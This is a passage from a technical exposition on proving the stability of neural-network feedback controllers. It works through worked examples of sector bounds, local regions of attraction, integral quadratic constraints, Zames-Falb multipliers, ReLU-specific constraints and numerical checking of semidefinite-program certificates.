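where D_α, D_β and Λ are diagonal matrices of the αᵢ, βᵢ and λᵢ. The weights of the network and the sector bounds are known numbers. P and Λ are unknown and enter linearly, so this is an LMI. For a plant with two states and a network with 64 neurons, the matrix has 66 rows and the solver has 67 numbers to find: three in P and 64 in Λ.

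As in the scalar proof, V decreases because every added term is nonnegative along the real loop. Because the inequality is strict, V falls by at least ε‖δx‖² at each step for some fixed ε > 0, and the state converges geometrically. If the sector bounds hold for all inputs, the state converges from every starting point. Calafiore and El Ghaoui include a decay rate in the test by replacing XᵀPX with ρ²XᵀPX. A solution for some ρ < 1 then proves that √V is at most ρ times its previous value at each step.

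### A stable plant with one neuron

Take the stable plant of the earlier examples, now with an adjustable gain g in front of the tanh:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − g tanh(x(k)).

The small-gain limit is again 0.5. In the matrix test, the neuron's input is x itself and its output is w = tanh(x). With the sector [0, 1] and P = 1, the matrix of the quadratic form in x and w is

[ −0.75,  λ − g/2 ;  λ − g/2,  g² − 2λ ].

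For g = 1.2 and λ = 1, the added constraint is 2w(x − w) ≥ 0 and the matrix becomes

[ −0.75,  0.4 ;  0.4,  −0.56 ].

The matrix is negative definite because its diagonal entries are negative and its determinant, 0.42 − 0.16 = 0.26, is positive. The loop is therefore globally stable at more than twice the gain that the small-gain test permits.

The multiplier does not need to be exactly 1. For general g the matrix is negative definite when

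λ² − (g + 1.5)λ + g² < 0.

At g = 1.2, any λ between about 0.73 and 1.97 satisfies the inequality. The range narrows as g grows and vanishes at g = 1.5, where the loop itself loses stability. The decay rate is also exact. At g = 1.2, the smallest ρ that satisfies the inequality is 0.7, the magnitude of the linearised factor 0.5 − 1.2.

### Why the global test fails on unstable plants

If every neuron has the sector [0, 1], setting δw = 0 in the matrix inequality removes the constraint terms and leaves AᵀPA − P ≺ 0, which has a solution only if the plant is stable without a controller. This is true for any network weights, because the sector always contains the zero function.

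The test rejects the network u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for the unstable plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), even though the network equals −x and turns the plant into the stable system x(k+1) = 0.2x(k). One remedy is to add a linear term Kx to the controller, as the small-gain test also required, which replaces A by A + BK. Another is to use an activation function whose slope is never zero. A leaky ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.5 lies in the sector [0.5, 1], and Calafiore and El Ghaoui certify a controller with two such neurons for this plant at every state.

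A tanh network without a linear term has a bounded output, so its proof must be local.

### Local sectors and interval propagation

On the interval from −d to d, the graph of tanh lies between the lines through the origin with slopes tanh(d)/d and 1, so its sector there is [tanh(d)/d, 1]. The lower slope is 0.76 for d = 1 and 0.33 for d = 3. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications*, a 2025 paper on controllers that update at irregular times, likewise uses local sectors because the global ones are too conservative for estimating a region of attraction.

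To use local sectors, the analyst needs an interval for the input of every neuron in the network. Yin and colleagues start from a box, a chosen interval for each neuron in the first layer, and compute the others by interval bound propagation, a method from research on verifiably robust networks. Activation functions in common use never decrease, so the endpoints of a neuron's input interval give the endpoints of its output interval. Let c be the vector of midpoints of the first layer's output intervals and r the vector of their half-widths. A second-layer neuron with weights y and bias b then has an input between

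yᵀc + b − Σ|yⱼ|rⱼ and yᵀc + b + Σ|yⱼ|rⱼ.

The same step carries the intervals through each later layer, at about the cost of running the network a few times.

The intervals are always valid, but they can be loose. Suppose two first-layer tanh neurons have inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. Their outputs lie between −0.46 and 0.46, and their sector is [0.92, 1]. A second-layer neuron that subtracts one output from the other then has an input interval from −0.92 to 0.92 and the sector [0.79, 1]. If the two first-layer neurons have identical weights and biases, the difference is always zero, but interval propagation treats their outputs as independent. This overestimate can build up in deep networks.

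For a ReLU neuron whose equilibrium input is zero, a local sector is no tighter than the global sector [0, 1], because every interval around zero contains both the flat part and the part with slope 1. If the equilibrium input is v* > 0, the neuron is exactly linear for deviations up to v*. For a wider interval with half-width d > v*, the sector's lower slope is v*/d.

Engineers still use this procedure in new applications. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) computes local sectors this way for networks that control a spatially distributed process from its edge. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) combines local sectors with a quadratic Lyapunov function for small power grids.

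### Keeping the state where the sectors hold

A local sector bound is useless once the state has moved to where it no longer holds. Consider

x₁(k+1) = 1.2x₁(k) + x₂(k) − tanh(x₁(k)),  x₂(k+1) = 0.5x₂(k).

The neuron's input is x₁, so at the state (0, 10) the input is zero, the centre of any box. But the next two values of x₁ are 10 and about 16, and the loop diverges. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) states that the region where a sector bound holds is not in general a region of attraction.

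The theorem deals with this through a second set of LMIs, one for each neuron in the first layer. Let Wᵢ be that neuron's row of W₁, and let its input stay within dᵢ of the equilibrium value. The condition is

[ dᵢ²,  Wᵢ ;  Wᵢᵀ,  P ] ⪰ 0,

which is equivalent to WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ dᵢ². The left-hand side is the square of the largest value that Wᵢδx takes on the ellipsoid δxᵀPδx ≤ 1. So the condition places the whole ellipsoid inside the region where the first-layer inputs stay in their box. Later layers need no conditions of their own, because interval propagation derived their intervals from that box.

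If the state is in the ellipsoid, the local sectors hold, so the first LMI guarantees that V decreases and that the next state is also in the ellipsoid. By induction, a state that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it, V decreases at every step, and the loop converges to the equilibrium. The ellipsoid is therefore part of the region of attraction. To make the ellipsoid large, Yin and colleagues minimise the trace of P, the sum of its diagonal entries, in the same optimisation.

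### The unstable plant with one neuron

For the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh(x(k)), take the box |x| ≤ d and let α = tanh(d)/d. The matrix in the first LMI is

[ 0.44P − 2αλ,  (1 + α)λ − 1.2P ;  (1 + α)λ − 1.2P,  P − 2λ ].

With the global sector, α = 0 and the first entry is 0.44P, which is positive, so the test fails. With a local sector, a suitable λ exists exactly when α > 0.2. Try d = 4.9, for which α is about 0.204. With λ = 1.25P, dividing the matrix by P gives approximately

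[ −0.070,  0.305 ;  0.305,  −1.5 ],

and its determinant is about 0.012, so it is negative definite. The second LMI reduces to P ≥ 1/d². Choosing P = 1/d² makes the certified set {x : Px² ≤ 1} the entire interval from −4.9 to 4.9.

The condition α > 0.2 means tanh(d) > 0.2d, which holds for every d below the point, just short of 5, where the plant's growth and the controller's output balance. By choosing d close enough to that point, the analyst can certify any state in the true region of attraction.

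### Choosing the box

The box must be fixed before the solver runs, because d determines α, and α multiplies the unknown λ. If α and λ were both unknown, the inequality would no longer be linear. Yin and colleagues point out that a larger box leaves more room for the ellipsoid but loosens the sectors.

The one-state example hides the trade-off, because the largest box for which the test succeeds is also the best. The two-state loop from the previous example, in which x₂ pushes x₁, brings it out. Take Lyapunov functions of the form V = (x₁² + qx₂²)/d², so that the ellipse reaches exactly to the edges of the box at x₁ = ±d. In the worst case that the sector allows, each step multiplies x₁ by f = 1.2 − tanh(d)/d before x₂ is added. V decreases if

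q > 4 / (3(1 − f²)).

As d approaches 5, f approaches 1 and the required q grows without limit, which flattens the ellipse in the x₂ direction. The smallest permitted q gives these limiting sizes:

| Half-width of the box, d | Worst-case factor, f | Half-width of the ellipse in x₂ | Area of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.72 | 1.21 | 7.6 |
| 3.0 | 0.87 | 1.29 | 12.1 |
| 3.8 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 13.7 |
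| 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 11.5 |
| 4.9 | 0.996 | 0.38 | 5.9 |

The area is largest for d near 3.8, well below the largest feasible d. Minimising the trace of P instead gives d near 3, so the best box also depends on how one measures the size of the ellipsoid.

Yin and colleagues suggest giving every first-layer neuron the same half-width, solving the problem for a grid of half-widths, and keeping the largest ellipsoid. This reduces the search to one number, but different half-widths might work better for neurons with very different input weights. Constraints that link successive time steps can make larger boxes feasible, as they did in a vehicle-steering experiment by the same group.

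### Equilibria away from zero

The biases of a trained network usually move the equilibrium. The theorem allows for this by centring each sector on the neuron's equilibrium input v*. For tanh on an interval from a to b that contains v*, the lower slope is the smaller of two chord slopes,

(tanh(b) − tanh(v*)) / (b − v*) and (tanh(v*) − tanh(a)) / (v* − a),

and 1 is a valid upper slope.

Adding a bias of 0.1 to the unstable example gives u = −tanh(x) + 0.1. The equilibrium moves to about 0.126, and the region of attraction becomes the interval from about −5.5 to 4.5. The certified interval must be symmetric about the equilibrium, so it can extend at most 4.37 in each direction, from −4.25 to 4.5. The test therefore cannot certify the states between −5.5 and −4.25, although the loop converges from them.

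With larger biases, the equilibrium may not exist at all, as Wang, Seiler and colleagues note. This example always has at least one equilibrium, but once the bias exceeds about 0.61, the only one left is unstable. The analyst therefore has to compute the equilibrium before running the test.

Many controllers must also hold a machine at different setpoints, and each setpoint has its own equilibrium and its own local sectors. Pauli, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers*, extend the theorem to a range of setpoints. They add an integrator, which accumulates the tracking error and so removes any constant offset. Their certified set is an ellipsoid in the state and the setpoint r together:

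(x − x*(r))ᵀP(x − x*(r)) + (r − r₀)ᵀQ(r − r₀) ≤ 1,

where x here includes the integrator's state, x*(r) is the equilibrium for setpoint r, and r₀ is a nominal setpoint. The farther r is from r₀, the smaller the set of certified starting states. If the network's only input is the tracking error, its neurons have the same equilibrium inputs at every setpoint, and one local certificate covers them all.

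Pauli and colleagues tested the method on a linearised inverted pendulum, using a tanh network with two layers of five neurons trained to imitate a more computationally demanding controller. The global test failed, but the local test succeeded with a half-width of 0.345 for every first-layer neuron and covered setpoints from −0.2 to 0.2. Each semidefinite program took about a second or less to solve. When they requested a setpoint of −1, far outside the certified range, the loop diverged. They then added a reference governor, a rule that substitutes the closest setpoint for which the current state is certified, and the loop stayed stable and settled as near to −1 as the certificate allowed. They chose the box by hand and left optimising it to future work.

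### More neurons and more states

The two tanh examples with one state and one neuron are unusually favourable because in both, the real loop comes arbitrarily close to the worst case that the proof has to cover. In the first, the steepest line in the sector is the tangent to tanh at zero, so the worst controller in the family behaves like the real one near the equilibrium. In the second, the lower line of the sector meets the graph of tanh at the edge of the box.

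A second neuron is enough to break this agreement. Consider

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 2tanh(1.1x(k)) − 2tanh(x(k)).

The two neurons nearly cancel. Their combined output has the same sign as x and is at most 0.2|x|, so each step multiplies the state by a factor between 0.5 and 0.7, and the loop is globally stable. But the sector constraints also allow the first neuron to respond with its full slope while the second outputs zero. This gives a factor of 0.5 + 2.2 = 2.7, so the global test fails. Local sectors prove stability only for |x| below about 0.74, because the second neuron's lower slope bound must exceed 0.85. Trained networks often contain neurons that partly cancel, and the test becomes more conservative as the cancelling weights grow.

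With more states, the analysis also misses more of the region of attraction, because a quadratic V can only certify an ellipsoid and the true region is rarely one. For example, several independent copies of the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh(x(k)), treated as one system, have a hypercube with sides of just under 10 as their region of attraction. The largest ellipsoid that fits inside is a ball, which fills 79% of the region for two copies, 31% for four and 8% for six. The sector bounds are as good as in the one-state case, so the entire loss comes from the quadratic form of V.

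### What solver tolerances mean for the proof

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but SDP solvers work with rounded numbers. *Strict inequalities*, a documentation page for YALMIP, the modelling toolbox that Pauli and colleagues used, explains that solvers treat strict inequalities as non-strict and typically accept constraint violations of up to about 10⁻⁸. A solver can therefore report success although the matrix is not quite negative definite. Yin and colleagues suggest leaving a margin by requiring the matrix to be at most −10⁻⁶I, or checking afterwards that the solution is not on the boundary.

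A suitable margin depends on the units. Suppose x in the unstable example is a position in metres. The certificate for ±4.9 metres has P of about 0.042, so a margin of 10⁻⁶ is negligible. In millimetres, the same certificate has P of about 4.2 × 10⁻⁸, but the same margin requires V = Px² to fall by at least 10⁻⁶x² at each step. Since V cannot become negative, P must be at least 10⁻⁶, and the certified interval shrinks to 1,000 millimetres or less on each side. The analyst should rescale the states before solving.

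False certificates occur in practice. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) uses semidefinite programming to look for functions that separate a system's reachable states from its unsafe ones. In one of its examples, numerical error caused the software to return a function that does not separate them. The paper warns that this error grows with the size of the matrices, and the sector test produces large matrices when the network is large.

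It is safest to treat the solver's output as a candidate and check it separately. This is easier because the inequality is strict. If one pair P and Λ satisfies it, so does every pair close enough, including pairs with short decimal entries. *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs* (Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata, 2024) treats harder problems in which every solution may contain irrational numbers, but a strict LMI is not one of them. For their leaky-ReLU controller, Calafiore and El Ghaoui rounded P to 1.3006 and both multipliers to 0.7749, then recomputed the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. The largest was −2.23 × 10⁻⁵, far enough below zero that ordinary rounding error in a three-by-three matrix could not change its sign.

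For larger matrices, *Verification of Positive Definiteness* (Rump, 2006) gives a fast test that can prove a matrix is positive definite. The test subtracts a small computed amount from the diagonal and attempts a Cholesky factorisation, which writes a positive definite matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose. If the factorisation succeeds, the original matrix is positive definite, even allowing for all rounding errors. The analyst applies the test to P and to the negative of the LMI matrix. A version for matrices with uncertain entries also covers the rounding errors made in assembling the LMI from the network's weights. *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) lists other remedies, including symbolic checking of the result and solvers with unlimited precision, which can handle only small problems.

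Rounding can also invalidate the sector bounds. If the computed value of tanh(d)/d is slightly too large, the constraint is false near the edge of the box, so the analyst should round lower slopes down and upper slopes up. Solver error can violate the LMIs that keep the ellipsoid inside the box, because minimising the trace of P pushes the ellipsoid against the sides and a small error can then push it through. Multiplying P and Λ by the same number, slightly above 1, shrinks the ellipsoid back inside the box. The first LMI still holds because both unknowns scale together.

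## Constraints that link time steps and neurons

A sector bound treats each neuron at each time step as a separate unknown, so the proof must also cover a component whose gain jumps between the sector's two limits from one step to the next. A real activation function cannot do this because it is the same function at every time step. In most networks, it is also the same function at every neuron.

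The omission can be decisive. Take a plant whose next state depends on its last two commands:

x(k+1) = 1.2u(k) − 0.9u(k−1), with u(k) = tanh(x(k)).

Near zero, the state oscillates and shrinks by about 5% per step. Replacing the tanh with a gain that repeats the pattern 1, 1, 0 makes the oscillation grow by 8% every three steps. Starting from x = 1 with no earlier command, the state runs through 1, 1.2, 0.54 and −1.08, and then the sequence repeats with the sign reversed. This switching gain stays in the sector [0, 1], so no test based on that sector alone can prove the tanh loop stable, but a constraint that compares successive steps can.

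### Filters with memory

A dynamic IQC makes the comparison with a filter, a linear system that exists only in the proof. The filter takes in the activation's input v and output w and starts from ψ(0) = 0:

ψ(k+1) = A_ψψ(k) + B₁v(k) + B₂w(k),  r(k) = C_ψψ(k) + D₁v(k) + D₂w(k).

Its state ψ stores earlier values, so r(k) can combine the present with the past. The constraint is

Σ r(k)ᵀM r(k) ≥ 0, summed from k = 0 to N.

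The IQC is hard if this inequality holds for every finite N, and soft if it holds only for the infinite sum and only for signals of finite energy.

The simplest useful case is the off-by-one IQC, which Yin and colleagues added to their local sectors. For an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, let p(k) = v(k) − w(k), the part of the input that the activation removes. The filter stores p(k−1), one number per neuron, and the constraint is

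Σ w(k)[p(k) − p(k−1)] ≥ 0.

The constraint holds because w and p never fall when v rises, and both are zero at v = 0. Their values over time therefore have the same order. A sum of products of paired values is greatest when both lists are in the same order, so pairing each w with the p of its own step gives a sum at least as large as pairing it with the p of the step before. The switching gain does not preserve this shared order, because only w is nonzero when the gain is 1 and only p is nonzero when the gain is 0. Individual terms of the sum can be negative, for example while a positive input is falling, so the constraint cannot be checked one step at a time.

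Whether a constraint is hard can depend on how the filter computes it. Pairing in the other direction gives Σ p(k)[w(k) − w(k−1)] ≥ 0, which is also hard. If the filter instead adds each product w(k)p(k) one step late, its terms become w(k−1)[p(k−1) − p(k)]. The infinite sums still agree for signals that die out, but the late sum up to a finite N lacks the final product w(N)p(N). For a tanh neuron whose input goes from 1 to 2, the late sum is about −0.61, so this version is only soft.

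Local proofs depend on whether the constraint is hard or soft. The Lyapunov function V is now quadratic in x and ψ, and it may rise for a few steps. A hard constraint guarantees that V never exceeds its starting value, which keeps the neurons' inputs inside the box where the local bounds hold. With a soft constraint and no further argument, V could temporarily exceed that value and the inputs could leave the box. Since the filter starts at zero, the certified set of plant states is the slice of the ellipsoid at ψ = 0.

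### Zames-Falb multipliers

The off-by-one IQC belongs to a family that George Zames and Peter Falb published in 1968, building on work by R. O'Shea. It allows comparisons with any number of other time steps:

Σ w(k)[p(k) − Σⱼ hⱼp(k−j)] ≥ 0,

where the weights hⱼ are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. If the activation is odd, like tanh, the weights may also be negative, provided that their absolute values add up to at most 1. A multiplier is causal if it compares w(k) only with earlier values of p, and acausal if it also uses later ones. Acausal multipliers do not require anyone to predict the future, because the filter can pair the present p with a stored w instead.

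The two-command plant shows why both directions are useful. Take a single weight h that pairs the present p with the previous w. For a signal of frequency ω, with c = cos ω, the frequency test of Megretski and Rantzer becomes

0.1 + 1.2h − (1.2 + 1.9h)c + 1.8c² > 0 for all c between −1 and 1.

With h = 0, only the sector bound remains, and the left-hand side is −0.1 at c = 1/3. With h = 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.7 − 2.15c + 1.8c², which never falls below 0.05, so the tanh loop is stable from every starting state. The causal off-by-one constraint does not prove stability here for any weight between 0 and 1, but it does with h = −0.5, which is allowed because tanh is odd.

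Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021), in *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities*, put acausal multipliers into a hard form and so made them available for local proofs about neural controllers. They also used two richer classes of constraint. The full-block circle criterion starts from the fact that the sector bound allows us to write w = Δv, where Δ is a diagonal matrix whose entries lie between the αᵢ and the βᵢ. Any symmetric matrix Π with

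[I ; Δ]ᵀ Π [I ; Δ] ⪰ 0 for all such Δ

gives a valid constraint, including matrices with terms that multiply the signals of different neurons. This criterion makes fuller use of the sector bounds but adds no new facts about the activations, so it still fails on the two-command plant. The Yakubovich criterion adds the slope restriction between successive steps, w(k) − w(k−1) = Δ′(v(k) − v(k−1)), where the entries of Δ′ lie between the slope bounds.

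The classes differ greatly in the number of free weights. The last column gives this number for a network with two layers of 32 neurons, using comparisons one step back and one step forward for Zames-Falb multipliers.

| Constraint class | Free weights for n neurons | Two layers of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Sector bound, one weight per neuron | n | 64 |
| Zames-Falb, each neuron separately | 3n | 192 |
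| Zames-Falb, linking neurons within a layer | 3 × (sum of squared layer widths) | 6,144 |
| Full-block circle | n(2n + 1) | 8,256 |
| Zames-Falb, linking all neurons | 3n² | 12,288 |
| Full-block circle with Yakubovich | 2n(4n + 1) | 32,896 |

The weights account for only part of the computation. For the full-block classes, the condition on Π must hold for infinitely many matrices Δ. The usual remedy is to check only the corners of the box that contains them, which requires an extra sign condition on Π, but with 64 neurons the box has 2⁶⁴ corners. For the Zames-Falb classes, the main computational burden is the filter's memory, because every stored number enlarges the Lyapunov matrix.

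### The vehicle-steering experiment

Yin and colleagues measured the benefit of the off-by-one IQC on a model of a car that keeps its lane at 28 metres per second. The four state variables are the car's distance from the lane edge, its heading error and their rates of change. A network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning, sets the steering angle. The angle saturates at 30 degrees, and the proof must also cover an unknown actuator error with a gain of up to 0.1.

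With a half-width of 0.6 for every first-layer neuron, sector bounds alone certified an ellipsoid whose matrix P had a trace of 4.4. Adding the off-by-one IQC reduced the trace to 2.9, which means a larger ellipsoid, and raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. Yin and colleagues describe this determinant as proportional to the ellipsoid's volume, but the volume is proportional to its square root, so the certified region grew by a factor of about 1.85, not 3.4. The IQC also allowed looser sectors, raising the largest half-width for which the test succeeded from 0.67 to 1.4.

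Pauli and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2021 with the same controller and searched for the best half-width instead of fixing it:

| Constraints | Smallest trace of P | Largest feasible half-width | Unknowns | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector bounds | 3.842 | 0.67 | 98 | 0.88 s |
| With causal Zames-Falb | 2.726 | 1.47 | 2,754 | 124 s |
| With acausal Zames-Falb | 2.696 | 1.51 | 9,442 | 2,095 s |

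The causal multipliers, here identical to the off-by-one IQC, lowered the trace by 29% and took about 140 times as long. The acausal multipliers lowered it by another 1% and took 17 times as long as the causal ones. Most of the added unknowns are entries of P. Storing one number per neuron raises the number of states from 4 to 68 and the number of independent entries in P from 10 to 2,346. Storing two per neuron raises the number of entries to 8,778. For this controller, the causal multipliers were worth having and the acausal ones hardly were, although the two-command plant shows that the acausal ones can be the more useful. The better search also improved on the 2020 results without any new constraint, from 4.4 to 3.842 and from 2.9 to 2.726.

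### Neurons that share an activation function

The ordering argument works for neurons as well as for time steps. If two neurons apply the same function φ, the points (vᵢ, wᵢ) and (vⱼ, wⱼ) lie on the same graph, and the slope restriction between them gives

(wᵢ − wⱼ)² ≤ (wᵢ − wⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ).

*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) includes this inequality in its description of ReLU networks. Its effect is clearest for a network that always outputs zero:

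f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The input weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, −1) both have norm √2, so the product of the norms bounds the gain from the origin by 2. Separate constraints on the neurons place each output between 0 and x, so the difference is at most |x| and the bound is 1. The right side of the coupled constraint contains vᵢ − vⱼ, which is 0, so the two outputs must be equal and the bound is 0, which is exact.

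The same inequality proves global stability for the loop with two nearly cancelling neurons, which the global sector test rejected:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 2tanh(1.1x(k)) − 2tanh(x(k)).

Let d be the difference between the two outputs. The inputs differ by 0.1x, so the coupled constraint is d(0.1x − d) ≥ 0. Adding 20 times this quantity to the change in V = x² gives

(0.5x + 2d)² − x² + 20d(0.1x − d) = −0.75x² + 4xd − 16d²,

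which is negative unless x and d are both zero.

Zames-Falb multipliers can link neurons by replacing the weights hⱼ with matrices. Pauli and colleagues tested them on a linearised inverted pendulum controlled by a bias-free network with two layers of five tanh neurons. Multipliers that treated each neuron separately barely improved on sector bounds. Linking the neurons within each layer, or across both layers, gave clearly larger certified regions. In this example, the gain came from using the fact that the neurons share an activation function, and comparing time steps added very little.

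### Why coupling can fail for differences

Bias-free networks are a special case. With biases, a stability proof works with deviations from the equilibrium, and neuron i then applies the shifted function

φ(vᵢ* + δvᵢ) − φ(vᵢ*),

where vᵢ* is its equilibrium input. Two neurons with different equilibrium inputs have different shifted functions. Pauli and colleagues therefore use links between neurons only when the network has no biases and the equilibrium is at zero. Links between time steps survive, because each neuron's shifted function stays the same throughout.

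Lipschitz bounds run into the same difficulty even without biases, because they compare two arbitrary inputs. This is the error that Pauli and colleagues found in the coupled version of LipSDP. Besides the cosine network, their 2020 paper gives a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. The first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0. The second neuron's input rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. The input changes are δv = (1.5, 1) and the output changes are δw = (0, 1). The coupled constraint would require

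2(δw₁ − δw₂)[(δv₁ − δv₂) − (δw₁ − δw₂)] ≥ 0,

but the left-hand side is 2 × (−1) × 1.5 = −3. The paper prints −2, a slip that does not affect the conclusion. Each neuron still obeys its own slope restriction, so the corrected version with a diagonal T stands.

The correction does not rule out every link between neurons. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, found one that does hold for differences between any two inputs:

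(δv₁ − δv₂)² + 2δw₁δw₂ ≥ 0.

If the two inputs move in the same direction, so do the outputs, and both terms are nonnegative. If they move in opposite directions, δw₁δw₂ is at least δv₁δv₂, and the left-hand side is at least δv₁² + δv₂². They also characterised all the quadratic constraints that ReLU satisfies for differences. On a network with three hidden neurons, the usual diagonal LipSDP gave a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528, and adding the new inequality did not change it. The complete set lowered the bound to 1.1817, which matches the largest ratio of output change to input change found among ten million random input pairs to four decimal places. Using the complete set requires 4ⁿ matrix conditions for n neurons.

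### Constraints for ReLU alone

Slope restrictions also omit much of what is specific to ReLU. For an input v, the output w is never negative and never less than v, and it always equals either 0 or v, so w(v − w) = 0. Because this last constraint is an equality, its multiplier may have either sign.

The other two facts are linear inequalities, which do not fit directly into a quadratic test. *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (Ebihara, Waki and colleagues, 2022) turns them into quadratic constraints using copositive matrices. A symmetric matrix Q is copositive if zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every vector z with no negative entries, which is a weaker requirement than Q ⪰ 0. For a layer of ReLU neurons, the stacked vector z = (w − v, w) has no negative entries, so zᵀQz ≥ 0 is a valid constraint for every copositive Q. One such constraint is that the product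 of any two neurons' outputs is nonnegative.

Checking copositivity is computationally intractable in general. Ebihara and colleagues therefore restrict Q to sums of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries, which keeps the problem a semidefinite program (SDP). This restriction excludes no copositive matrices up to size 4 × 4. The same SDP can also include Zames-Falb multipliers, so the result is no more conservative than with those multipliers alone.

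In 2024, Vahedi Noori and colleagues derived the complete set of static quadratic constraints for ReLU. ReLU is linear once the signs of its inputs are fixed, so a quadratic constraint is valid exactly when a copositivity condition holds for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns that n neurons can have. In a test system with four ReLUs, earlier constraints proved stability for feedback gains up to about 0.70, while the complete set proved it up to about 1.10. Computing 20 performance bounds took 22.1 seconds with the complete set and 17.5 seconds without it, but the number of conditions doubles with each extra neuron, which limits the method to small problems.

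The paper also proves that only two functions satisfy every constraint in the complete set: ReLU and its mirror image, −ReLU(−v). A quadratic form has the same value at (v, w) and (−v, −w), so it cannot separate them. If the ambiguity were settled once for the whole trajectory, it would do no harm in a linear loop without biases, because the loop with the mirror image behaves like the original with all signs reversed. But static constraints also allow the component to switch between the two functions at every step. The loop

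x(k+1) = −a w(k), with w(k) = ReLU(x(k)) and a > 0,

reaches zero within two steps for every a: a positive state becomes negative, and a negative state produces no command. If the component may switch, it can pass every state through unchanged, and the loop diverges for a > 1. The identity function also satisfies every slope-based constraint, so Zames-Falb multipliers cannot get past a = 1 either.

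One ReLU constraint across time is enough. From the second step on, x(k) = −a w(k−1), and the equation w(k)² = w(k)x(k) gives

w(k)² = −a w(k)w(k−1) ≤ 0,

because outputs at different times are both nonnegative. So w(k) = 0. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, build hard IQCs from products of this kind, across both neurons and time steps. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025), by the same group, had introduced them for a single ReLU. The repeated version contains the Zames-Falb constraints for repeated slope-restricted functions as a special case, and a longer filter memory can never worsen the best bound.

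They tested the constraints on a small recurrent network with two ReLU neurons by bounding the gain from disturbance to output. For comparison, they used the static constraints of *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) on a lifted system, which treats a block of N + 1 time steps as one long step. Smaller bounds are better:

| Constraints | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
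|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, dynamic filter | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU, lifted static | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| Slope-restricted, dynamic filter | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Slope-restricted, lifted static | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |

The first step of memory made the largest difference for both dynamic filters. The slope-based bound then stopped improving at 1.698, while the ReLU bound kept falling. Lifting helped less at the same N because it links steps within a block but not between blocks. Every case took less than 1.5 seconds, though the network had only two neurons.

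### Stronger tests than Zames-Falb

When only an activation's slope bounds are known, Zames-Falb multipliers long provided the strongest known stability test for a single component. The control theorist Joaquin Carrasco conjectured that no stronger test existed. Kharitenko (2026) disproved the conjecture in *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*, starting from a small counterexample that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found.

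For this two-state plant, Zames-Falb multipliers prove stability for slopes up to about 1.84, and an earlier criterion proves instability from 2.1471. Kharitenko considers a window of N successive steps and uses the full ordering argument that inputs and outputs, with zero added to each list, must have the same order. Each possible order gives a copositivity condition. With N = 5, the new test proves stability for slopes up to 2.1466, which closes nearly all of the gap. For a slope of 2, Kharitenko gives a certificate in exact fractions, so that result does not depend on solver accuracy.

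The number of orders is (N + 1)!, or 720 for N = 5. The same argument applies to neurons that share an activation function, but applying it to the ten neurons of the pendulum network would require about 40 million conditions for a single time step.

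## Certificates for uncertain and nonlinear plants

Most of the proofs so far assumed a linear plant with exact matrices A and B. A real pendulum doesn't fit this assumption, because gravity's torque depends on the sine of the angle, the motor has a torque limit, and nobody knows the friction exactly. Yin and colleagues' second theorem covers such plants. It handles the unknown and nonlinear parts of the plant the same way the first theorem handles activation functions. The analyst removes them from the equations and keeps a quadratic constraint on their inputs and outputs.

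### A linear model and a block for the rest

The plant becomes a linear model in feedback with a block Δ that contains everything else:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B₁q(k) + B₂u(k),
p(k) = C x(k) + D₁q(k) + D₂u(k),  q = Δ(p).

The analyst knows the matrices exactly, but knows only that Δ belongs to a declared set, such as all causal systems with a gain of at most 0.1. A causal system's output never depends on future inputs.

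If Δ satisfies a hard IQC with filter output r and matrix M, the theorem's main condition is

V(k+1) − V(k) + 2 Σ λᵢ(δwᵢ − αᵢδvᵢ)(βᵢδvᵢ − δwᵢ) + r(k)ᵀM r(k) < 0

for all states, neuron outputs and block outputs q that are not all zero. As with the off-by-one IQC, V depends on the plant's state and the filter's state, and q is a free variable like the neuron outputs. P, the λᵢ and M all enter linearly, so one SDP finds them together. Summed over time, the neuron terms and the IQC terms are nonnegative, so V never exceeds its starting value, and further LMIs keep the ellipsoid where the local sectors hold, as before. The ellipsoid then gives a robust region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the loop converges for every Δ in the declared set.

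For a small case, take the stable plant of the earlier examples with a controller gain of 1.2 and add a model error q:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 1.2tanh(x(k)) + q(k),

where the gain from x to q is at most 0.25. With V = x² and suitable weights on the two constraints,

(0.5x − 1.2w + q)² − x² + 2.4w(x − w) + 4(x²/16 − q²)
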